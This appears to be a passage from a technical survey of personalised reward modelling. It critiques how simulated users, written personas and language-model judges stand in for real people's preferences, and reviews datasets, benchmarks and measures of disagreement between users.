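At 0.001, a hundred simulated users amount to about ten users with roughly ten near-copies each. This affects how to interpret the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose method, PAFO, aims to make reward models fairer to people with unusual tastes. They define the minority as the 15 users in 100 whose choices the others share least. With so little mixing, these 15 are probably the users who follow the one or two reward models that differ most from the rest.

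### Users built from UltraFeedback

Poddar and colleagues simulated users in a similar way from UltraFeedback's attribute scores to test Variational Preference Learning, a method they introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). The method compresses a user's past choices into a short list of numbers, which the reward model then uses. It correctly predicted 61.5% of new choices by users seen in training, compared with 50% for guessing.

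Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, reproduced this test as closely as they could and got 61.6% with their own method. The two methods are quite different but do equally well, which suggests that the simulated choices themselves may be hard to predict, perhaps because GPT-4's scores are noisy or close together.

For their main experiments, Barreto and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's prompts and responses but ignored its scores. They wrote programs to measure 13 features of a response, such as its length, its number of adverbs and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. A simulated user either likes (+1) or dislikes (−1) each feature, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 users. The user adds the values of the liked features, subtracts those of the disliked ones and picks the response with the higher total. Half of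 these possible users dislike long answers, unlike Xu and colleagues' HelpSteer2 users.

The researchers can also set how similar the users are by changing p, the probability that a user likes a given feature. Users vary most at p = 0.5 and are identical at p = 1. The method under test is given only the users' choices and must infer which features matter.

### What recent papers do with these datasets

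Researchers give different reasons for building users in these ways. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses HelpSteer2 to test whether a model can adjust to different attribute targets, because the dataset "can be directly repurposed with minimal changes". Xu and colleagues use both HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM to "separate response realism from user realism", and they also test their method on real people's choices. They call HelpSteer2 the "real-human" counterpart of PersonalLLM. People rated its responses, but the simulated users' preferences come from random weights.

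In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) train one reward model for each of UltraFeedback's four attributes and combine them with weights. They argue that users "often struggle to determine the optimal preference combination" for a prompt, so a small model chooses the weights for them. This model takes only the prompt as input, so two people who ask the same question get the same weights. The paper begins with the differences between users, but this part of the method adapts to questions rather than to users. The paper also describes UltraFeedback's scores as human preferences, although GPT-4 gave them.

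The way the small model learns its weights is also doubtful. For each preferred response in the training data, Liu and colleagues give the most weight to the attribute with the highest reward. But if both responses were perfectly truthful, truthfulness cannot have decided the choice, even if it had the highest reward. We can infer what the person cared about only from how the two responses differ.

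*Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does use the differences. Its method aims to ask a user fewer questions by skipping those whose answers follow from earlier choices. In the example with helpfulness and concision, a user who picks B (3, 3) over A (4, 1) must have a w of at most 2/3. If the next pair is (4, 0) and (3, 3), there is no need to ask, because the second response wins whenever w is below 3/4. The method keeps a set of weight vectors that fit the user's past choices and looks for pairs that those vectors rank differently.

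The study takes only prompts from UltraFeedback for its main training. A separate model, Prometheus 2, scores new responses on five fixed dimensions: correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality. The researchers justify this by saying that such dimensions "can fortunately be evaluated automatically". Kimi-K3, a language model, stands in for the user and picks the better response.

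In the personalisation test, three other language models replaced Kimi-K3 in turn. Each gave the feedback during training and then judged the results. The new method beat the best alternative by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. This shows some ability to adapt to different judges, but the judging template contained only the prompt and the two responses, with no description of a person, so each "user" was one model's idea of a good answer.

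### Would real preferences fit a weighted sum?

People often want a moderate amount of an attribute, but a weighted sum assumes that they always want more or always want less. Suppose three equally helpful answers have verbosity scores of 0, 2 and 4. A positive weight on verbosity favours the longest and a negative weight favours the shortest, so no weight describes a user who likes the middle one best. Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot to produce answers with chosen attribute scores, and found that asking for a moderate 2 on complexity and verbosity gave better answers than asking for a 4.

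The formula also lets a high rating on any attribute make up for a low rating on another. For a user who weights correctness and concision equally, a completely wrong but perfectly concise answer gets the same score as a completely correct but maximally verbose one. Few people asking about the dose of a medicine would consider those answers equally good.

Barreto and colleagues defend linear preferences on practical grounds. Once a model has learned a good set of features, fitting a new user's weights is a simple statistical problem that needs only a few of that user's choices. The features can be complicated, such as "close to medium length". This is a good defence of weighted sums over learned features, but it doesn't apply to a study that uses five fixed ratings.

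Simulated users with linear preferences can also favour linear methods. Xu and colleagues' reward model represents each user as a set of positive weights that add up to 1, and their HelpSteer2 and PersonalLLM users are defined the same way. Barreto and colleagues' method and simulated users are both linear too. More flexible methods did worse in their experiments, probably because they had too many parameters to fit from ten examples. But even with more data, the extra flexibility could not have helped much, because the users had no non-linear preferences to learn.

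The formula further assumes that an attribute means the same thing to everyone. The score s(x, y) has no term for the user, so an explanation of inflation is equally complex for an economist and a 12-year-old. HelpSteer2's raters did not fully share such a scale. Their agreement was 0.43 for complexity and 0.55 for verbosity, even after the researchers had removed many of the inconsistent ratings. (Coherence also has low agreement, but partly because most responses were close to the maximum, which pushes κ down.)

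### Can pooled scores be taken apart again?

Changing the weights on average scores does not recover individual raters' preferences. Suppose two raters score a short and a long answer for helpfulness. One gives the short answer 4 and the long answer 0, and the other does the reverse. Both answers average 2, so no weight on helpfulness can recover either rater's preference.

HelpSteer2 would have excluded this prompt altogether. Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings that agreed most for each response, and their contractor removed annotators who often disagreed with others. They also dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining helpfulness scores were too far apart. In all, about half of the annotations were excluded. They acknowledge that some of this disagreement may reflect "individual preferences". The filtering makes sense for training a population-wide reward model,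 but it removes much of what a study of individual users needs.

PersonalLLM has the same problem one step later, because its reward models learned from pooled human preferences. Barreto and colleagues found that the reward models they used as simulated users agreed a great deal, so they removed every example on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority. They expect real individuals to differ more than these models.

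Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated users with people by having a population of simulated users answer questions from OpinionQA, a collection of opinion surveys, and measuring how closely the spread of answers matched that of the American public. The simulated users scored 0.839, where 1 is a perfect match, and represented 59 of 60 demographic groups better than any of the language models in an earlier study. This is some evidence of realistic variety, but a high score is not hard to get. For Asian Americans, for example, the simulated users scored 0.839 and ada, one of OpenAI's small early models, scored 0.819. The test also compares whole populations, so the simulated users could score well even if none of them held a combination of views that a real person holds.

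### Are these the qualities people disagree about?

UltraFeedback's attributes are poorly suited to simulating users with different preferences, because hardly anyone wants an untruthful answer or one that ignores the instructions. Simulated users can differ in how they trade off these attributes, but such trade-offs arise only when every available answer has some fault, which will happen less often as models improve. Coherence scores in HelpSteer2 are already high, averaging 3.6 out of 4.

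Verbosity and complexity are better choices, since people clearly differ over them. They still leave out most of what the people in PRISM and Community Alignment could disagree about. None of the attributes records whether an answer to someone in grief affirms their faith, or which side of a political question it favours. Barreto and colleagues' features are neutral enough for anyone to like or dislike, but few people choose between answers by the number of adverbs. Zollo and colleagues mention culture, politics and aspects of personality as sources of differing tastes, and they mixed reward models to try to go beyond a list of named attributes. The simulated users can have tastes that nobody has listed, but only those that the ten reward models already reflect.

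### What known weights make possible

The main advantage of simulated users is that their preferences are known exactly. When a method mispredicts a real person's choice, the method may be wrong, or the person may have been careless or changed their mind. If a simulated user always picks the response with the higher weighted total, any wrong prediction is the method's error. Researchers can also compare the weights the method inferred with the true ones, or check its predictions on any pair of responses, including pairs nobody has compared.

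Simulated users also let researchers change one thing at a time. Barreto and colleagues derived a mathematical limit on how far a reward model's error on new data can differ from its error in training. For a fixed number of comparisons, the limit is lowest when every comparison comes from a different person. To test the theory, they varied the number of simulated users and how much those users disagreed, then measured accuracy on 500 new users. As predicted, accuracy rose with the number of users in training. With real people, each setting would need a new round of recruitment, and researchers could not control how much the participants disagreed.

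Zhao and colleagues' measure of how unusual a user is depends on the same advantage, because it requires every other user's verdict on each of that user's pairs. An ordinary reward model, which ignored who the user was, predicted 88% of the majority's choices but only 57% of the minority's. Although the users are artificial, this shows how a model with good average accuracy can still serve some users poorly.

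Controlled experiments can reveal problems with a method too. Xu and colleagues reversed a share of the training labels on HelpSteer2 to test how well their method handles wrong labels. Its lead over the strongest alternative was largest, at 6.7 percentage points, when they reversed half of the labels. Labels reversed at that rate are pure noise, so the lead cannot come from learning the users' tastes.

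Zollo and colleagues say that they do not offer a "high-fidelity depiction of human behavior". They write that feedback from people would be the gold standard, but that getting it throughout the development of a method is "impractical or even impossible". They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Methods that improved on ImageNet also improved in real applications, even though telling 120 breeds of dog apart is not a realistic task. The comparison is encouraging, but PersonalLLM's users do not represent real people, whereas ImageNet's photographs show real dogs, so whether progress carries over has to be tested separately.

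Artificial tastes can also make a useful method look useless. Barreto and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten of a simulated user's choices and asked them to predict another. Both did no better than chance, while the researchers' own method was right about 70% of the time. Each simulated user's 13 likes and dislikes were independent of each other, so the language models couldn't benefit from learned patterns in people's preferences, for instance that someone who likes plain words may also like short sentences. Those patterns could help them predict a real user's choices.

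## Can written personas and language-model judges supply the missing preferences?

A user simulated with a weighted formula has only the tastes the researcher put into it, while a written persona can convey more. If a prompt describes a retired nurse who keeps goats and dislikes jargon, a language model can choose for her between almost any two answers, even when they differ in ways no attribute score records. Researchers can collect any number of these choices for as many invented people as they like. But each choice is a model's prediction of what someone like that would want, and in tests against real people's choices, these predictions have beaten chance by only a modest margin.

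### The usual recipe

Most studies of this kind follow the same four steps:

1. **Take prompts,** often from a general instruction dataset or from PRISM.
2. **Write personas.** A persona can be a single preference ("answers should be concise") or a page about someone's job, family, beliefs and habits.
3. **Generate responses,** either with the persona in the model's instructions or without it.
4. **Let a language model choose.** The judge reads the persona, the prompt and two responses, and picks the response that the persona would prefer.

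A judge's score j(x, y, p), where p is the written description, replaces the person's own score r(x, y, u). Researchers carry out the steps differently across four datasets.

In Personalized Soups (Jang and colleagues, 2023), users differ in how expert, how informative and how friendly they want an answer to be. Each of these three dimensions has two opposite poles, so there are eight possible users. The Multifaceted Collection (Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers many more preferences. The version used in *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) has 107, in 18 groups. According to *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), each persona in the collection comes with one question and three answers. That is too little to learn a persona's taste from examples, so a model has to rely on the persona's written description.

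PERSONA has more detailed users. Castricato and colleagues started from individual records in a US Census Bureau survey and added personality scores, values and quirks. GPT-4 then filled in details such as lifestyle. To make a preference pair, GPT-4 answered a question without seeing the persona, then rewrote its answer to reflect the persona's values. The researchers assumed that the persona would always prefer the rewritten answer. When they asked a model to play the persona and choose, it picked the rewritten answer 96% of the time.

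The fourth dataset, *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025), uses real people as its personas. GPT-4 named 50 famous people who differ on 11 topics, such as Bernie Sanders for liberal politics. It then wrote questions that each person might ask an assistant, along with contested questions shared by everyone chosen for the same topic. Zephyr, a small open model, wrote 50 candidate answers to each question without any information about who was asking. The researchers kept four answers that differed in content but received similar scores from an ordinary reward model, so that general quality would not decide the choice. GPT-4 then picked the best of the four on each person's behalf.

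| Dataset | Source of prompts | Source of users | Source of responses | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | general instructions | 8 combinations of style preferences | a model told which style to use | GPT-4 |
| Multifaceted Collection | general instructions | combinations of written preferences | a model told what the user wants | GPT-4, given the persona |
| PERSONA | PRISM | 1,586 invented Americans | GPT-4, before and after seeing the persona | none; the rewritten answer wins by assumption |
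| WikiPersona | GPT-4 | GPT-4's picture of 50 famous people | Zephyr, without the persona | GPT-4, judging as that person |

Nobody in these datasets chose an answer on their own behalf, but two of the teams checked their labels with people. Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 participants, assigned four to each of 20 personas, and asked them to choose between answers as that persona would. GPT-4's agreement with the participants, measured by κ, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. For WikiPersona, human annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels 78% of the time.

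These checks show that people and GPT-4 draw similar conclusions from the same information about someone, but not that the conclusions are right, because the participants were imitating someone else rather than giving their own preferences. When the persona is a famous person, anyone can check a label against what that person has said in public. But Tang and colleagues warn that their personas' opinions are not those of the real people, and suggest getting labels from the people themselves.

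### How two studies from 2026 use personas

*MATO* introduces a method that steers a model towards several stated preferences at once and gives more weight to any the answer has neglected so far. Luo and colleagues tested it on 945 questions from the Multifaceted data, each with four randomly assigned preferences. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each preference, using the dataset's marking guide, and an answer passed if all four scores were at least 3. With Llama-3.1-8B, 34% of ordinary answers passed. Adding the preferences to the prompt raised this to 66%, and MATO reached 73%.

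Luo and colleagues study only preferences that the user has stated, and say that inferring them is outside the study's scope. A persona here is in effect a list of instructions, and a language model with a marking guide can reasonably check whether an answer follows them. Amulet, which had the best average score in most of its own tests, passed only 32% of the time with the same Llama model. It was built to handle one preference at a time, so four at once is a harsh test. Still, a method that scores best with one kind of simulated user can do worse than no steering with another.

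*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name that learns from the changes a user requests after a first reply. It records how the assistant's internal state differs between the first reply and a later one, averages this difference over many conversations, and adds the average to that state when the assistant answers a new question. The researchers tested the method with 40 simulated users built from public LinkedIn profiles, which list jobs and education but not what someone likes in a chatbot's answer.

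A language model with the profile played each user in 60 conversations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the same profile, then compared answers on new topics. The best version of the method raised the average Elo rating of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,364 to 1,605. (Elo ratings come from chess, and a lead of 241 points means winning about 80% of comparisons.)

As a control, the researchers steered answers for five of the users with differences learned from other users. For Qwen3-8B, answers steered with the user's own difference rated 32 to 72 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 55–60% of comparisons. The method therefore captures something about the individual profile. But these margins are much smaller than 241 points, so much of the improvement probably comes from changes that most of the simulated users like. This comparison is rough because the ratings come from different sets of matches.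 The owners of the LinkedIn profiles never saw an answer, so the study can't show whether they would have liked any of these changes.

### What circular evaluation secures and what it hides

In UPSHIFT's tests, the same profile shapes both the conversations the method learns from and how its answers are judged. Kim and colleagues give the clearest defence of this kind of circular design, arguing that "the data construction process and evaluation pipeline must be identical". If a persona's training labels favour short answers and its test labels favour thorough ones, a method that learned the training labels perfectly will still score low, and nobody can tell whether the method or the labels caused the low score.

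Evaluation by people is difficult because each new method produces new answers, and only the person who made the original choices can say whether those answers suit them. Researchers would have to return to the same people for every method they test, and those people would have to apply the same standards as before. Kirk and colleagues brought PRISM participants back for *PRISM-X*, but few teams can do this routinely.

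Kim and colleagues therefore built the Perspective dataset by taking ten personas from the Multifaceted Collection and having GPT-4 Turbo score answers as each persona would, for an average of over 7,600 questions per persona. Their method, Drift, describes a persona's taste as a weighted mix of attributes such as "concise" and "emotional", estimates the weights from 50 to 100 choices, and uses them to steer a model's answers. A reward model trained on all of GPT-4 Turbo's labels scored Llama-8B's steered answers higher than its ordinary ones 61% of the time, and a GPT judge chose the steered answers 63% of the time.

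Any laboratory can repeat this test, and it works for answers written after the labels were made. A low score also points to a fault in the method, since the standard has not changed.

But the two results are not independent evidence that Drift satisfies users. The reward model learned from one GPT model's interpretation of the personas, and the judge applies a similar interpretation directly. Both results measure closeness to the judge's score, j(x, y, p), not to the user's own score, r(x, y, u). If the judge misreads a persona, the same mistake appears in the training labels and the test, so it never lowers a method's score.

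Suppose a judge always favours long, technical answers for engineer personas, but only 60% of real engineers want them. A method that sends every engineer a long, technical answer would score 100% with the judge but fail the other 40% of real engineers. A method that found out which engineers like short answers would be better, but it couldn't score higher on this test because every simulated engineer has the same taste.

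Using a different model as the judge can catch one model's quirks, such as favouring its own phrasing, but not a stereotype that the models share. Luo and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a second judge alongside GPT-4o. Castricato and colleagues found substantial agreement between leading models playing the same persona, and they take this as support for using models in place of people. But models trained on similar text could also agree because they reproduce the same mistaken stereotype of, say, what a rural churchgoer wants to read.

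Kim and colleagues also ran one test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could predict real people's choices. They gave it the descriptions that PRISM participants had written of themselves and of what they wanted from a chatbot. It was right about 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The participants wrote their own descriptions, so the low figure isn't due to invented biographies. Kim and colleagues suggest that people can't fully put their preferences into words, or that their choices don't match what they say they want. Either would be a problem for any method that replaces a person with a description.

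### How a model can succeed by spotting persona-written text

Another flaw in some persona datasets is that each user judges only responses written for that user, so a model can predict the choices without learning what anyone likes. This would matter even if the judge understood every persona perfectly. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* when explaining how they built their own simulated users.

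Suppose Ana likes plain language and Ben likes technical detail. For every question, a model writes a standard answer and then rewrites it to suit the user. Ana and Ben each compare the standard answer with their own adapted version and pick the adapted one. A reward model can get both choices right by always picking the adapted answer, which may be easy to recognise, for instance because it mentions the reader's circumstances. The reward model would then score 100% without any information about who was judging, but it would be useless for deciding whether Ana should get the plain answer or the technical one.

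Having all users judge the same responses fixes this problem. When Ana and Ben both compare the plain answer with the technical one, they choose differently, so any rule that ignores the user predicts exactly one of their choices correctly.

Eldagla and colleagues did this with 60 simulated users and 60 prompts. They chose ten qualities, and for each prompt a model wrote one response high in each quality and one low in it. That gave 20 responses per prompt and 1,200 in all, which every user could judge. Each user liked some of the qualities and disliked others. At least two users made opposite choices on 37% of the distinct pairs of responses. A model fitted to everyone's choices together was right only 52% of the time on new prompts, while models that included each user's own preferences reached 91%, so a model needs information about the user to do well on shared responses.

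The researchers also held out whole prompts for testing, along with every response to them. Otherwise, a model could do well by memorising which responses tended to win.

Eldagla and colleagues inferred the flaw from the design, but they also found a similar shortcut in practice and measured its effect. In the published code for LoRe, an existing personalisation method, the preferred response appeared as normal text and the rejected one as a computer-formatted list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the preferred response by its lack of brackets. Accuracy on new data fell from about 98% to about 59% when the researchers corrected the error. A trivial difference between preferred and rejected responses can thus account for most of a model's apparent success.

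In PERSONA's preference pairs, the preferred answer is always the one that GPT-4 rewrote for the persona, which is the structure that Eldagla and colleagues warn about. A rule that always picks the rewritten answer would match every label. This is a problem for anyone who uses the pairs to train or test a reward model. The benchmark that Castricato and colleagues built from their personas instead asks models to write answers for a persona.

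WikiPersona mostly avoids the problem, because Zephyr wrote its answers without knowing the user, and people chosen for the same topic share the same contested questions and answers. Its results still show how much the problem can affect a test. Tang and colleagues trained a separate model on each of ten people's choices and then tested it on the other nine. For those nine, the models improved on questions written for one person alone, but not on the shared contested questions. A good score on questions written for one person may therefore owe little to knowledge of that person.

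### How well do judges and reward models track individuals?

Dong, Hu and Collier ask this question directly in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024). Tang and colleagues cite the paper among earlier work that found GPT-4 judges a person's preferences about as well as another human does, but less reliably than the person themselves. He, Qi and colleagues cite it in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) as finding that available personas can be too sparse or too simple to predict someone's preferences on a particular task. Newer tests give more detail, but they differ in what they count as a correct answer.

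*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can pick out what matters in a long user profile. Its 288 profiles combine real people's answers to the World Values Survey with preferences about style. GPT-4o wrote pairs of responses that either took opposite sides on a question, such as the importance of family, or took the same side in different styles. The model is correct if it chooses the response that matches the profile. The survey respondents never saw these responses, so the test measures whether a model applies a profile consistently.

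With a full profile of about 200 statements about values and four about style, the best of six models chose correctly less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was over 99%. The second figure is so high largely because the researchers kept only conversations where GPT-4.1 chose perfectly from the relevant statements alone. The comparison still shows that the models often failed to find or use a preference that was in the profile. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and today's best models may do better.

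A longer persona therefore does not always help a judge. Even without a profile, the models mostly favoured secular responses over religious ones, and most preferred longer responses to shorter ones. When one response matched a user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. A judge standing in for a religious user who likes short answers may thus pick a short answer that the user would find objectionable.

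*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that the user would want an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and one that avoided them, and the first counted as correct. Human annotators confirmed the difference, giving the two kinds of answer average scores of about 4.9 and 1.5, on a scale from 1 to 5, for covering the user's points. But these annotators were not the users, who did not choose between the answers themselves.

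Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers, was the best model tested. It was right 72–76% of the time, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues conclude that current reward models struggle with personalisation, but the main test gave the models no information about the user. If the choices depended only on individual taste, a model without that information should be right half the time. A score of 76% means that much of what these users wanted was predictable from the question and the answers.

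Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what an individual wants and what people want in general. Their annotators rated the correct answers 4.9 or higher for helpfulness and the others between 4.3 and 4.6, which also suggests an overlap. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well a model adapts to a person.

In the study's further experiments, adding the user's past questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of the user's likely wishes, accuracy no longer fell, and it often rose above the level without any history. With the true list, accuracy was nearly perfect. As in *EVALUESTEER*, the hard part was working out which facts about the user mattered for the question.

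The researchers also tested whether a high score on their benchmark predicts better answers. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, or to guide that model's training. A larger model then scored the results against the users' lists. The rank correlation, which compares the reward models' order on the benchmark with their order by final answer quality, was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training. Two older benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

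Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a "faithful predictor", but the evidence for this is weak. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, the benchmark scored 0.92 out of 1 in the answer-picking test, compared with 0.66 and 0.70 for the older benchmarks. But the benchmark and the final marking use the same lists of wishes, so even a perfect correlation would show only that models which do well on the lists help to produce answers that do well on them, not whether users were more satisfied.

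**Predicting what people chose.** He et al. used the strictest standard of the three, the person's own choice. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option, and made 4,200 judgements in total. He et al. then tested how well language models could predict each annotator's choices on new pairs.

Random guessing among the three options would give an accuracy of 0.333. Without any information about the annotator, the models averaged 0.452 on harmlessness and 0.496 on helpfulness. With one to eight of the annotator's earlier judgements as examples, they averaged 0.480 and 0.510. Most of the improvement over chance therefore came from predicting which response is better in general, and personal data added only 2.8 percentage points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness.

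These averages include some poor set-ups, such as giving the model a log of the annotator's clicks, which often lowered accuracy. The researchers' recommended set-up gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight examples, each with the annotator's spoken explanation. The model reached 0.581 on harmlessness and 0.558 on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points higher than without personal data. The explanations help, but recording them took about five times as long per item as logging clicks, and few ordinary users would supply them.

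Some of the gain is personal, since an annotator's own examples worked better than another annotator's, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But the language models had no reliable advantage over the much simpler method of always predicting the annotator's most frequent choice, which is often right for someone who often says "neutral".

The models were particularly inaccurate when annotators disagreed with the majority, which happened on 20–23% of items. They predicted the annotator's exact choice in 36–37% of these cases, little better than picking at random among three options. Predicting the majority's choice would still do worse, since it would always be wrong in these cases.

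It is hard to say how much better a judge could do, because people don't always repeat their own choices, and even a perfect model of someone's taste would make some wrong predictions. He and colleagues note that having the annotators judge the same items again later would have given a ceiling for accuracy, but they did not do this. The four models they tested also date from 2024 and 2025.

| Test | What the model knew about the user | Whose judgement counted as correct | Accuracy | Random choice |
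|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghate and colleagues | full profile of values and style | the researchers' rule for matching responses to profiles | under 75% (best model) | 50% |
| Ma and colleagues | nothing, in the main test | the researchers' rule, based on a list of the user's wishes | up to 76% (best model) | 50% |
| Kim and colleagues, on PRISM | the participant's self-description and stated preferences | the participant's own | about 57% | 50% |
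| He and colleagues | one to eight earlier judgements | the annotator's own | 48% and 51% (averages) | 33% |

The tests use different tasks and models, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable. Only the last two measure agreement with a real person's choices, and in both, the models fail to match a large share of those choices. An accuracy of 75% on one of the first two shows that a model can apply a written standard fairly well, but it doesn't show that the model can predict what a particular person will like.

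In the study by He and colleagues, errors were also more common for annotators who disagreed with the others more often. The correlation between disagreement and accuracy was −0.46 on harmlessness and −0.68 on helpfulness. People with unusual tastes have the most to gain from personalisation, because a population-wide model serves them worst, but a language-model judge is also most likely to get their preferences wrong.

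## How much disagreement between users do the proxy datasets contain?

A personalised model can beat a population-wide model only where users disagree and each user's choices are stable enough to learn. Proxy datasets differ widely in both respects, so a method can look essential on one dataset and useless on another. Dong and colleagues proposed four measures for comparing datasets and applied them to Personalized Soups, Reddit TL;DR and PersonalLLM.

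### The four measures

- **Disagreement between users** is the share of response pairs on which at least one user's choice differs from the rest. These pairs are called contested here. A pair is highly contested if at least 30% of users go against the majority.
- **Consistency within a user**, or self-consistency, is how often a person would make the same choice again.
- **Minority users** are those who agree with the majority vote on fewer than half of the pairs.
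- **Room for personalisation** is the gap between a population-wide model's accuracy and the users' self-consistency.

| Dataset | Users | Contested pairs | Highly contested pairs | Each user's agreement with the majority | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 0.51–0.59 | 1 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 0.81–0.87 | unknown |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 0.33–0.93 | 1 |

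Dong and colleagues write that Personalized Soups has eight users, but their table lists six. The eight are the combinations of style preferences that Jang, Kim and colleagues used to evaluate their finished models in *Personalized Soups* (2023). When GPT-4 labelled the comparisons, it saw only one of the six individual preferences at a time, so the comparisons come from six simulated users with one preference each. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) also counts six profiles in the released data. A typical profile has nearly 9,000 comparisons, so six profiles account for roughly the 53,000 that Dong and colleagues report.

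The two synthetic datasets get a self-consistency of 1 by construction. This is accurate for PersonalLLM, because a reward model gives the same response the same score every time, but it is an assumption for Personalized Soups, since GPT-4 might change some of its choices if asked again.

### What lies behind the percentages

Personalized Soups reaches 100% because Jang and colleagues designed it around opposing preferences. For every user who wants an answer that a primary-school child could follow, another wants one that only a PhD student could. Their votes cancel out, leaving the majority close to a tie, so each user agrees with it only slightly more than half the time. By Dong and colleagues' definition, the dataset therefore has no minority users, despite the near-universal disagreement. Dong and colleagues describe this disagreement as an artefact that may limit how far results carry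 over to real applications.

In PersonalLLM, one user accounts for much of the disagreement. Dong and colleagues used eight reward models as the users, without mixing them. Only 16% of pairs are highly contested, meaning that at least three of the eight users dissent. On another 71%, one or two users dissent. User 8 agrees with the majority on 33% of pairs, so at least 67% would be contested even if the other seven users always agreed with each other.

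The 49% for TL;DR could arise without any difference in taste, though it looks high for annotators who worked to a shared standard. Suppose five annotators with identical tastes judge every pair. On 60% of the pairs, one summary is clearly better, and each annotator picks it 96% of the time. The other 40% are toss-ups. About 49% of pairs would then be contested and 26% highly contested, almost exactly the figures in the table. Contested pairs are evidence of differing tastes only if the same people would make the same choices again, and for TL;DR nobody knows whether they would.

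Dong and colleagues think that human self-consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. They note that people's answers are less stable when they have no strong views or when two responses are nearly alike. The figure comes from a rule of thumb in survey research that a Cronbach's alpha of 0.7 to 0.9 is desirable. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers to a set of survey questions correlate, not how often someone repeats a choice.

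### Working out the room for personalisation

In PersonalLLM, the population-wide model predicted 74% of the users' choices with the largest training set. The users are perfectly consistent, so personalisation could add up to 26 percentage points. The best personalised method reached 88%, gaining 14 of those 26 points.

The same subtraction is misleading for TL;DR. The population-wide model was right 64% of the time, so with a self-consistency of 90% the room for improvement would again be 26 points. But the best method gained only 4 points, and Dong and colleagues describe TL;DR as having little room.

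The discrepancy arises because a population-wide model can be inaccurate when users disagree or when it has failed to learn what they agree on. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would match each TL;DR annotator 81–87% of the time, 3 to 9 points below the assumed ceiling of 90%. (The true gap may be slightly larger, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority.) A better model of annotators' shared preferences could therefore gain most of the 26 points without any information about individuals. On Personalized Soups, however, even a perfect prediction of the majority would leave a gap of 41 to 49 points.

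Self-consistency is also only an approximate ceiling on how accurately a model can predict someone's choices. If a person picks the answer they really prefer 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will give the same verdict twice in only 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that knew their real preference would predict 90% of their choices.

### How much the choice of method matters

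Dong and colleagues compared eight methods and report that their accuracy can differ by 36 percentage points when users strongly disagree. That gap comes from the Personalized Soups dataset. The best method there, which learns a representation of each user together with a shared reward model, was right 86% of the time. Adding the user's ID to the prompt gave 50%, no better than guessing. With the largest training sets, the same two methods were 16 points apart on PersonalLLM and 7 on TL;DR.

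The ranking of the methods also depends on the amount of data. With only 1,000 training samples from Personalized Soups, the method that reached 86% with more data scored 55%, while training a separate reward model for each user scored 74%.

Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which learns from many users how to predict preferences from a few examples, did well on one proxy dataset and failed on another. On PersonalLLM, it reached 83% accuracy with 30 choices from a new user, close to the 85% of separate models trained on the full data. On Personalized Soups, it never exceeded 51%, even for users it had seen in training. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have recommended or dismissed GPO depending on which one they chose.

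On PersonalLLM, the method with the best average accuracy predicted only 57% of user 8's choices, compared with 83–95% for the other users. A separate model for user 8 predicted 71% of that user's choices, and the population-wide model predicted 35%.

### Does personalisation make models less safe?

Training on individual preferences might damage abilities that every user needs, an effect Dong and colleagues call the personalisation tax. They took a reward model that already did well on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, and trained it further on each dataset. They report declines of up to 20% on tests of safety and reasoning.

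| Trained further on | Safety accuracy, separate model per user | Safety accuracy, population-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 92% | 92% |
| Personalized Soups | 82% | 70% |
| PersonalLLM | 88% | 83% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 93% | 87% |

On all three datasets, the population-wide model lost more safety accuracy than the separate models did. Its reasoning accuracy also fell more on Personalized Soups, from 84% to 58%, compared with a fall to 77% for the separate models. The model that received user IDs also fell to 70% on safety, but it had learned nothing about the users.

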